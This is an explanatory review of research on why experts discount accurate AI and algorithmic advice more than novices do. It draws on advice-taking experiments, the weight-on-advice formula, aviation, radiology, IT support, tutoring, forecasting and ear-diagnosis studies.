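# Why domain experts reject competent AI assistance more than novices do

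## What counts as rejecting good advice, and how much should an expert discount it?

Several studies of advice-taking have found that people with long training in a task give less weight to good advice from a machine than beginners do, and that they sometimes end up less accurate because of it. Other studies have found no such difference. The findings differ partly because researchers have counted quite different behaviours as "rejecting" advice. There is also disagreement about how much advice an expert should take, since an expert has less to gain from it than a beginner and ought to take less. An *expert* here is someone with much training and experience in the task, and a *novice* is someone with little. Advice is *competent* if its source is, on average, at least as accurate as the person who receives it.

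On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta, Indonesia, hit a ridge near the top of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. The captain had 10,347 flight hours. He had also been lead test pilot during the certification of the aircraft's terrain-warning system, according to *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013), an account of the official accident report. The system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. Thirty-eight seconds before impact it sounded "terrain ahead, pull up", and then "avoid terrain" six times. The captain switched it off and told the co-pilot, "May be … database." The investigators concluded, in a finding quoted by FlightGlobal, that he took the warning for a database problem. Their simulations showed that the system was working properly and that the crew might have avoided the crash by acting within 24 seconds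 of the first warning.

In this crash, an expert pilot dismissed a correct warning, blaming it on a fault that such a system could really have had. We can't conclude from one crash that a less experienced pilot would have pulled up.

This behaviour also matters for AI oversight because developers use people's judgments of AI outputs to train systems and to decide which outputs to trust. If the best-qualified judges reject correct answers, developers train systems on those mistakes as well as on the judges' knowledge. The problem grows once a system is better than its judges. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge and correct such systems.

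### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists mostly measure advice-taking with the judge-adviser experiment. A participant estimates some number, sees an adviser's estimate of the same number, and then gives a final estimate, sometimes with a prize for accuracy. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

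Weight on advice is the fraction of the distance from a participant's first guess to the advice that the participant then moves. It is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the true answer was 164. A participant who first guessed 140 and then settled on 147 would have moved 7 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, a weight on advice of 0.30.

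That would be a typical response. Logg and colleagues put the usual shift in earlier work at 30–35% of the way toward the advice. People give their own opinion more weight than someone else's, a habit usually called egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) made it one of the two foundations of their account of advice-taking in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples with 17,296 people and found a slightly higher average shift of 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 42%. Participants moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

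The true average is probably somewhat below 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights on advice are missing from the literature. Researchers also usually score a participant who moves away from the advice as 0, which raises the average a little. *Seeking advice* points out that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases, so the average may not describe what individuals do. A mean of 0.40 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way to the advice, or from four who adopt it outright and six who ignore it. Most important here, Bailey and colleagues did not analyse the expertise of the person taking the advice, so their figure is a baseline for people in general.

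### Three habits behind a low weight

Someone who moves only 30% of the way towards an algorithm's answer may distrust algorithms, or may be reluctant to take advice from anyone. If the same person moves only 20% of the way towards a colleague's answer, the reluctance is general. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only whether it is labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person.

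In the photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues told half the participants that the 163 pounds came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. These lay participants under-used the advice, which was almost exactly right, but they relied on it more when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This is the reverse of *algorithm aversion*, the preference for human judgment over that of a more accurate algorithm.

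In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants estimated an item's rank and chose whether a statistical model's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. The model was chosen by 88% of participants when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by 66% when the alternative was their own. In a study that only compares the machine with the participant's own judgment, some of what looks like distrust of machines will therefore be attachment to one's own answer. Experts could differ from novices in either tendency, and the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' research heavily discounted advice from both models and people.

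Failing to tell good advice from bad is a separate problem, and researchers can't detect it from the weight on advice unless some of the advice is bad. In the photograph experiment, moving further towards 163 pounds nearly always improved an estimate, so a participant who accepted all advice without question would have done best.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

When advice is simply right or wrong, and a person either takes it or does not, there are four possible outcomes:

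| | Person accepts the advice | Person turns it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Advice is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

How often a person accepts or rejects correct and wrong advice depends on their discrimination and their acceptance threshold. *Discrimination* is how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice, and the *acceptance threshold* is how convinced they must be before accepting any. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, without changing discrimination.

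A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a radiologist finds correct advice more convincing than wrong advice on average, but with considerable overlap (two bell curves one standard deviation apart). With a lenient threshold, the radiologist accepts 84% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. With a strict threshold, those shares fall to 50% and 16%. If an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, the lenient radiologist rejects about 151 correct answers and accepts 25 wrong ones, making 176 errors. The strict radiologist makes 483 errors, 475 of them by rejecting correct answers. Someone with no medical knowledge who accepted every answer would make 50. A modest ability to spot mistakes can therefore do harm when mistakes are rare, because the expert rejects many correct answers for each mistake caught.

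That count treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If a false acceptance does harm A and a false rejection does harm R, a person should accept advice whenever the probability that it is correct exceeds A/(A + R). A pilot who obeys a false terrain warning wastes some fuel and may look foolish in front of a customer, such as the one in the Superjet's cockpit jump seat. If ignoring a true warning is 99 times as bad, the pilot should obey whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true.

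Outsiders can change the consequences of rejecting advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock jurors. In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Jurors were also less likely to side with the plaintiff if they learned the AI's error rate. A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to follow the AI more readily and order extra scans, a form of defensive medicine that worries Bernstein. The legal pressure would reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances, without making radiologists better at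 telling which flags are right.

In real clinics it is harder to tell whether a rejection comes from a high threshold or poor discrimination. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 55,000 women, an AI and two radiologists examined the mammograms, and radiologists then discussed the flagged ones and decided whom to recall for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the counts as 86 of 1,886 and 263 of 1,858. Yet 19 of the 86 women recalled after an AI flag had cancer (22%), compared with only 9 of the 263 recalled after a radiologist's flag (3.4%).

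The radiologists seem to have needed much stronger evidence to act on an AI's flag than on a colleague's. Another explanation offered in the study is that the AI may have picked up signs that radiologists find hard to see, which would limit their ability to tell which flagged women had cancer. Cancer rates among all recalled women can also differ between two groups even if the radiologists applied the same threshold to both, because a threshold concerns the borderline cases. These figures don't include false rejections, since counting the cancers among the 1,800 AI-flagged women who were not called back depended on later follow-up.

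### The best weight for an expert and for a novice

For numerical estimates there is an exact answer to how far a person should move. Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and s_a the spread of the adviser's. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and approaches 1 if both parties tend to miss in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose also that neither party is systematically too high or too low. A person who gives the advice weight w then has an average squared error of

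(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

and this is smallest at

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

If the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the formula gives 0.5. This is why the usual benchmark in this literature is to give a similarly accurate stranger's estimate the same weight as one's own.

For example, an expert with an error spread of 10 and a novice with a spread of 20 might both receive advice from an adviser with a spread of 8 whose errors are unrelated to theirs (r = 0).

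| | Error spread alone | Best weight on advice | Error spread at the best weight | Error spread after moving a third of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Novice | 20 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 13.6 |

Although the adviser is better than both the expert and the novice, the expert should give the advice much less weight than the novice should. A lower weight among experts is therefore partly correct. We need to explain only the gap between the weight a person gives the advice and the weight that would have served them best. If both move a third of the way toward the advice, as people typically do, the expert falls short by 0.28 and the novice by 0.53, and the novice loses far more accuracy as a result. Researchers who found weights of 0.45 among experts and 0.60 among novices could even report that experts resist advice and miss that the experts were closer to their own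 optimum.

This defence of experts has a limit, because the best weight on advice is at least 0.5 whenever the adviser is at least as accurate as the expert, whatever the correlation between their errors. An expert who moves only a third of the way towards such advice is therefore giving it too little weight. With unrelated errors, a weight of one third would be right only if the adviser's errors were about 1.4 times as widely spread as the expert's.

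An expert should give a more accurate adviser more weight, not less, when the two tend to make the same mistakes. The best weight on the advice rises from 0.61 when their errors are uncorrelated to 0.71 at r = 0.5, and it reaches 1 at r = 0.8. The more their errors overlap, the less the expert's own estimate can correct the adviser's.

The benchmark also complicates the finding that lay people like algorithms, because they can favour an algorithm over a person and still under-use it more. In a later experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. If those people's errors are independent, the best weight for their average is 314/315, or practically 1, compared with 0.5 for the single person. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and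 the person 0.24, so they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

In practice, nobody knows s_h, s_a and r. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) adds the weighted mean to an earlier comparison of two simpler strategies, taking the plain average and choosing whichever estimate seems better. In that earlier work, averaging won in most situations. With perfect knowledge of the spreads, the weighted mean does at least as well as either strategy, because averaging is just a weight of 0.5 and choosing is a weight of 0 or 1, but people have to guess the weight and may guess badly. The expert in the table would lose almost nothing by averaging, with an error spread of 6.4 against 6.2 at best. The novice would end at 10.8 by averaging and would do better to adopt the advice whole, for a spread of 8. Not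 knowing the adviser's exact quality therefore does little to justify an expert's barely moving, provided there is reason to think the advice competent.

### When the answer is yes or no

Many decisions leave no difference to split. Either the scan shows a tumour or it does not, and if the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let the person be correct with probability p and the AI with probability q, and let their errors be independent. Then, given that they disagree, the AI is right with probability

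q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If an AI is right 95% of the time and an expert 80% of the time, they will disagree on about 230 of 1,000 questions. The AI will be right in 190 of those disagreements and the expert in 40, or about one in six. A novice who is right 55% of the time will be right in about one disagreement in sixteen. Experts should therefore override the AI more often than novices do, if they can tell which disagreements they are right about. If they can't, they will make the fewest errors by always deferring to the AI.

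These odds shift quickly as systems improve. If the expert and the AI are each right 80% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, it is right in 83% of disagreements. At 99%, it is right in 96% of them, and the expert in only about one in 26. A habit of overriding the AI that was harmless with an early version may cause many errors two versions later, even though the expert is no worse at the job.

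Shared errors again increase the proportion of disagreements in which the more accurate party is right. If their errors were independent, the expert and the 95% AI would both be wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 questions. If they instead tend to get the same hard questions wrong, and are both wrong on 30, the AI is right in 170 of 190 disagreements, or 0.89.

However, p and q have to come from the right kind of case. Cancer is rare in screening, so an AI can have a very high overall accuracy while most of its positive flags are false alarms. In the Swedish trial, even among the AI-flagged women whom radiologists chose to recall, only 22% had cancer. When a radiologist doubts a flag, the relevant figure is the reliability of the AI's flags, which may be far lower than its advertised accuracy.

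### When an override is still justified

All these calculations use averages, but an expert may know something about a particular case that the averages don't reflect. An expert who is right 80% of the time overall may have grounds for 99% confidence on one question. If experts with such grounds really are right 99 times in 100, and the AI is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree falls to 0.16, and the expert should override it. The AI can also be less reliable for a known reason. If a blurred image lowers its accuracy to 70%, an ordinary 80% expert who disagrees with it is more likely right than wrong, since the AI's chance of being right is then 0.37. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the expert should override the AI when their own probability of being right in this case is higher than the AI's.

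Only information that those probabilities don't already include can justify changing them. This could be a documented weakness of the system in this type of case, the result of a separate check, or evidence the machine did not have, such as a past operation that explains a shadow on the scan. Going over one's original reasoning again doesn't justify a change, because that reasoning is already part of the 80%, and neither does general knowledge that such systems sometimes fail, because the AI's 5% error rate already covers it.

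The Superjet captain's remark about the database was general knowledge. The terrain database could have been faulty, but he had no evidence that a fault had caused this warning. Low cloud covered most of the ground, the crew's chart gave limited terrain information, and the flat area he had seen on the terrain display shortly before lay in a different direction. Switching off the alarm would have been defensible if he had been looking down at open plain in clear air.

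Sometimes an expert can ask for evidence that is easier to check instead of accepting or overriding the advice. In July 2026 a colleague sent the mathematician Kevin Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean version arrived four hours later, and Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the result was correct, according to the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. An experimenter who scored only his first reply would have recorded a rejection of correct advice, but Buzzard had postponed his verdict until he had evidence he could check quickly. The captain, by contrast, had at most 24 seconds, which was too little time to investigate a database but possibly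 enough to climb and turn away.

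## Do professionals lose accuracy by discounting algorithmic advice?

Researchers have to measure how accurate professionals' final judgments are to show that they are wrong to give advice little weight. Logg and colleagues measured this in their fourth experiment, with people who work in US national security.

### National security professionals and online workers

A government employee sent the survey to national security mailing lists, and 70 professionals took part, most of them government staff or contractors. For comparison, Logg and colleagues recruited 301 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph from the earlier experiment. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016; that a North American country, the EU or one of its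 members would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of that year; and that the United Kingdom would formally notify the EU before July 2017 that it was leaving.

Participants then saw advice of 163 pounds for the weight and 20%, 12% and 54% for the three events, and answered again. The percentages came from Good Judgment Open, an online tournament in which thousands of people compete to predict world events. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the numbers, and others read that people had.

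The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the online workers did (by 0.60 standard deviations), and less than the 30% that is usual in advice-taking research. The online workers relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals discounted it heavily under either label, so a dislike of machines can't explain why they gave it so little weight. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attorneys similarly gave less weight to advice about legal verdicts than law students did.

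Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. On their scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The professionals and the online workers were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the online workers did better, because they moved further towards it and the professionals did not. Participants made their first forecasts before they saw any label, so this difference should come from how they used the advice.

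The evidence for lost accuracy is thin, though, because it rests on three questions. The advice scored 0.08 on the Tesla question, 0.42 on the British question and 1.55 on the sanctions question, where lower scores are better. It had given the sanctions a 12% chance, and they happened. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 anyone could get by answering 50% all three times. Following the advice could still help people whose first guesses were confident and wrong. But on the sanctions question, anyone who started above 12% lost accuracy by moving towards the advice.

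Two of the outcomes were also close. Tesla fell 3,770 cars short, and the sanctions came on 29 December. If both had narrowly gone the other way, the advice would have scored 1.28 on the Tesla question and 0.03 on the sanctions question. Recruiting more people wouldn't have helped, since they would all have forecast the same three events. The evidence that professionals gave the advice little weight is much stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate.

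The two groups differed in more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, while about half of the online workers were women, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The professionals also weren't all regular forecasters. On a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day), they averaged 3.7 for how often they made forecasts at work, against 2.3 for the online workers. The analysis also pooled all four tasks, including guessing a stranger's weight and Tesla's sales, which a career in national security doesn't help with. The low weight the professionals gave to advice may be a general habit of people in this profession rather than a result of knowing the subject.

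### An algorithm at the IT help desk

Comparing two groups also can't show what happens to people in between. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company, from newcomers to people with 15 years in the field. They handle "help tickets", requests from colleagues about problems such as lost passwords. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for solving them, and finding the right set can take half an hour.

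A new tool compared a ticket's text with the instructions and listed the most likely matches. The worker chose one, checked details such as the server address, and let the tool carry it out. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. A worker who doubted all the suggestions could "release" the ticket for someone to handle by hand later, and it counted as unresolved.

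In a four-hour session, most workers received four tickets to solve by hand and near-identical versions of the same four to solve with the tool. Overall the tool made almost no difference, with workers solving 70% of tickets with it and 68% without. But the effect varied a great deal with experience:

| Years of IT experience | Change in share solved when using the tool, all tickets | Same, leaving out repeated tickets |
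|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 points | −1 point |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| Over 9 | −5 points | +5 points |

Allen and Choudhury describe this pattern as an inverted U, and the curve they fitted peaks at roughly seven years of experience. The most experienced workers did about as well with the tool as without it, so they missed a gain that less experienced colleagues made.

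The right-hand column is a stricter test because it excludes tickets the worker had already seen in the other format. In that column, the drop after nine years shrinks from 25 points to 16, which could be chance given the standard errors. The gain for workers with three to six years of experience also disappears. We can be more confident that the tool hurt the newest workers than that it stopped helping the most senior ones.

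Rejecting the tool's suggestions made the workers less accurate overall. They rejected a correct top suggestion on 14% of tickets and a wrong one on just under 4%. They chose the right instructions 80% of the time, but would have done so 90% of the time if they had always taken the top suggestion.

The least and the most experienced workers rejected good suggestions about as often as each other, while workers with moderate experience rejected fewer. A study that compared only the least and most experienced workers would have found almost no effect of experience.

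Allen and Choudhury explain this by two opposing effects of experience. As people gain experience, they get better at judging suggestions, quickly at first and then more slowly. They also become more averse to taking advice, and after some years the growing aversion outweighs the small further gains in ability. On this account, newcomers reject good suggestions because they can't recognize them, while senior workers reject them because they prefer their own judgment.

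The tickets workers released fit this account. Newer workers released harder tickets, which took their peers about nine minutes longer than the tickets those workers had attempted. The most experienced workers released tickets that were no harder than the ones they kept, so difficulty was probably not why they released them. In interviews, newer staff said they hadn't known what to do with a ticket. Senior staff talked about the damage a wrong action could do to connected systems and about having to answer for it. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience.

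That caution may have been more sensible than the scores suggest. The wrong instructions might take down an important server, while releasing a ticket only means that someone solves it by hand later, yet Allen and Choudhury counted a released ticket as a failure. They also couldn't tell whether senior workers doubted the suggestion itself or the tool's ability to carry it out.

Measures of accuracy can leave out other things a business cares about. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. A manager there who baked more than the forecast called for might have misjudged demand but still helped the business. The same paper describes a large retail field experiment in which AI forecasts did best on their own when demand was uncertain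 and the forecast was for the near future, while human adjustments improved forecasts in stable conditions over longer periods. A manager whose overrides have worked well in one part of the job may therefore make forecasts worse by overriding them in another.

### Tutors who judged praise

Experts who reject more good advice might also catch more bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often people rejected correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, comparing 47 trained tutors with 48 non-tutors recruited online. After a short training module, participants read what a tutor had said to a student and judged whether it was effective praise, meaning praise for effort on something specific. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. In most rounds, participants also saw a verdict from GPT-4, sometimes with an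 explanation, and 80% of these verdicts were correct.

| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| False rejections (wrong answers when the AI was right) | 18% | 11% |
| False acceptances (wrong answers when the AI was wrong) | 70% | 80% |

The figures with AI are averages over the four ways Chen and colleagues displayed its advice. The tutors accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained, since the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, by accepting all of the AI's advice.

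The tutors were no better than the non-tutors at telling good advice from bad, but they had a stricter threshold for accepting it. They ended up agreeing with 82% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, while the non-tutors agreed with 89% and 80%. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the radiologist, both pairs of figures put the two curves about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the two groups discriminated equally well. If these rates stayed the same, the tutors' strictness would make them more accurate than the non-tutors only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

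The tutors may also not have been experts at this task. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were slightly less accurate than the non-tutors, so their own accuracy could not justify their stricter threshold.

### Careful checking against the clock

Experts can also get less done without rejecting any suggestions, because checking them takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science task. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and each participant had the same AI agent to write and run the code.

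The task's data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information. When the AI did the whole task unaided, it built the stand-in from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. The resulting model therefore looked more than 90% accurate, but this figure didn't show whether it could predict who had left.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported data-science experience. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned what the AI had done. Only two experts finished with a working analysis and example results, compared with six novices. The experts' work scored somewhat higher for validity (59% against 50%), and they understood what they had made much better (51% against 22%). But of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had the same flaw in it and didn't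 notice, including four experts.

Seven of the eight experts were in the group that reported more trust in AI, and trust tended to rise with expertise. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. The half-hour limit may also explain much of the unfinished work, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. But the study does show that an expert can trust an AI and still check its work closely. Someone who saw only the unfinished notebooks might have blamed algorithm aversion.

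### Forecasters and AI forecasts

The national security professionals discounted forecasts that were labeled as an algorithm's but came from a crowd. Professional forecasters can now consult AI systems that are about as accurate as they are. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 points that summer, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

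The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result on another test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because the professionals and the bots forecast the same events in the same season.

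In mid-2025 a professional forecaster could reasonably have given the bots' forecasts much less weight than their own. At the end of 2026 doing so probably makes a professional's forecasts less accurate, except perhaps for the very best forecasters.

People may not use an AI's help well even when the AI is as accurate as they are. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) reports that AI assistants improved human forecasting accuracy by 23% in a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. This average doesn't show whether the better forecasters used the assistants less.

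A pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), suggests that such averages can hide a lot of variation. Ming tested 77 students and local adults in Berkeley, California, who were not skilled forecasters. They forecast real questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Ming's version of the Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 100, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, and the AI models alone averaged 5.5.

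Those who had AI fell into three groups, which Ming identified afterwards from the way they had worked:

- 24 people mostly adopted the AI's answer, and scored 10.4.
- Nine people used the AI to check a guess they had already made, and scored 31.7.
- Nine people went back and forth with the AI, exploring what might change the outcome, and scored 3.8. This was better than any of the models alone but slightly worse than the betting market, at 3.5.

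Together these 42 people averaged about 13.5, hardly better than the people without AI. Those who started from their own guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. Professionals may be more likely than students to start with a firm guess, and so to use an AI in this way, but Ming didn't test any professionals. The groups were also small, and their members differed in other ways. For example, those who went back and forth with the AI scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity, so their accuracy may not have come from the way they worked.

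### How expert were the experts?

Experts would be justified in giving advice less weight if they were more accurate than novices, but these studies give little sign that they were. The tutors did no better than the non-tutors when both worked without AI. The national security professionals were no more accurate than the online workers, even when both groups thought the advice came from people. At the help desk, more experienced staff had more success working by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant and is hard to interpret because senior staff received tickets meant for their level. Researchers classified people by job, training, years of work or self-description, none of which guarantees skill at the task being studied.

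Allen and Choudhury suggest that the field matters too. It is hard to learn from experience in world politics because the causes of events are unclear. Years in the job may make people more resistant to advice without making them much better at forecasting. IT workers find out whether a repair has worked, so experience should improve their ability more, which could explain why the senior ones at least didn't do worse with the tool. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same experiment in both fields.

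The studies disagree most about novices. Online workers and non-tutors took more advice than the professionals did, but the newest IT staff turned down good suggestions about as often as the most senior. The junior IT workers told Allen and Choudhury that they would rather solve a ticket by hand than risk having to fix the tool's mistakes. The online workers had no such repairs to worry about, so they may have accepted advice readily because little was at stake as well as because of inexperience.

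## Do senior clinicians turn down correct AI recommendations more often?

Medicine is a better test than tutoring or forecasting because senior clinicians are often more accurate than their juniors at the task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals made decisions with an AI's help. Ten of the studies examined whether expertise affected how people used the AI's recommendations. In five of them, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and in the other five there was no clear relationship. Attitudes differed more consistently, with experts trusting the AI less or finding it less helpful in four studies out of five.

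The evidence leans towards experts being more reluctant. If expertise made no difference, some studies should by chance have found experts agreeing with AI more often, and none did. But the evidence is too mixed to support the claim in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

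Clinicians can also agree less with an AI without rejecting good advice. Some of the advice in these studies was wrong, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow the wrong advice. Many researchers also counted only how often the clinician and the AI gave the same answer. An expert who is usually right will often agree with an accurate AI without taking its advice, so high agreement can hide a reluctance to listen. Researchers can avoid the problem of wrong advice by giving only correct advice, as in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where every disagreement was a rejection of correct advice.

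The accuracy results don't show whether senior clinicians reject correct advice more often either, because that requires counting the rejections. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI help changed the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six in which non-experts gained more, and two in which experts did. But experts have less room to improve, so they would be expected to gain less even if they used the advice perfectly. The studies also defined expertise differently, 12 of the 45 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only two took place in real clinics.

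### Professors and residents examining ears

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to check this. Three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents (residents are doctors training in a specialty) looked at 100 pictures of eardrums, taken with a small camera at a hospital in Seoul. For each picture, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same pictures in a new order, this time with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 pictures correctly. It didn't explain its diagnoses or show how confident it was.

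When the AI's diagnosis differed from the one a doctor had given three months earlier, the professors rejected the AI's more often than the residents did. The professors accepted it in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for the senior residents and 80% for the junior residents. The final diagnoses are needed to work out how many of the professors' rejections were mistakes.

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 26 times. In 11 of these cases their final diagnosis was correct, so the AI must have been wrong. In the other 15 their final diagnosis was wrong. The AI was probably right in most of those, but there were three possible diagnoses, so both could have been wrong. At most 15 of the 26 rejected recommendations were therefore correct.

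The professors' number can't be much lower than 15, however. The AI was wrong about five pictures, so the three professors received 15 wrong recommendations in total. They rightly rejected 11 of these and accepted two, so at most two of the 15 doubtful cases involved a wrong recommendation. The professors therefore rejected correct advice 13 to 15 times. The same reasoning gives 10 to 16 times for the senior residents and 32 to 40 for the juniors.

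| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first | 50 of 76 | 157 of 187 | 188 of 236 |
| False rejections in these cases, at most | 15 of 63 (24%) | 16 of 168 (10%) | 40 of 219 (18%) |
| False acceptances in these cases | 2 of at least 13 | 5 of at least 19 | 9 of at least 17 |
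| Extra correct diagnoses from always accepting, at most | 4 of 300 | 2 of 500 | 32 of 500 |

The professors rejected the largest share of correct advice, but this did little harm to their accuracy. If they had accepted all 26 recommendations they rejected, they would have corrected at most 15 diagnoses and spoiled 11. The senior residents might even have become less accurate by accepting everything, since they were right in 14 of their 30 rejections. Rejecting advice hurt the junior residents' accuracy most, because their own diagnosis was right in only eight of 48 cases.

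The AI was wrong in 17–20% of its disagreements with professors, compared with 7–11% of its disagreements with junior residents, so the professors had more reason to reject its advice. But they rejected it in 34% of their disagreements, about twice as often as they should have.

The professors seem to have turned down correct advice because they had a strict threshold for accepting any. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the radiologist, correct and wrong advice were 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations apart for the professors, 1.9 to 2.4 for the senior residents, and 0.8 to 1.4 for the junior residents. On this rough measure, the professors distinguished correct from wrong advice better than the junior residents but no better than the senior residents, and they needed more convincing than the senior residents to accept it. All of these estimates depend on very few wrong recommendations,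 and the professors' estimate depends on just two that they accepted.

### Changing one's mind when the AI agrees

The rejections counted so far don't explain why the professors ended up less accurate than the senior residents. With the AI's help, the professors got 269 of 300 diagnoses right, 16 fewer than the 285 the AI would have got alone. If they had always accepted the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first diagnosis, they would have got only two to four more right.

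The other 12 to 14 came from pictures on which the professors had originally given the same diagnosis as the AI. Three months later, when they were shown that diagnosis, they gave a different, incorrect one. Yi and colleagues think such changes reflect normal variation in a doctor's judgment from one occasion to another. This is plausible because the doctors typically spent three seconds on a picture, and few people would answer 100 quick questions the same way twice, three months apart.

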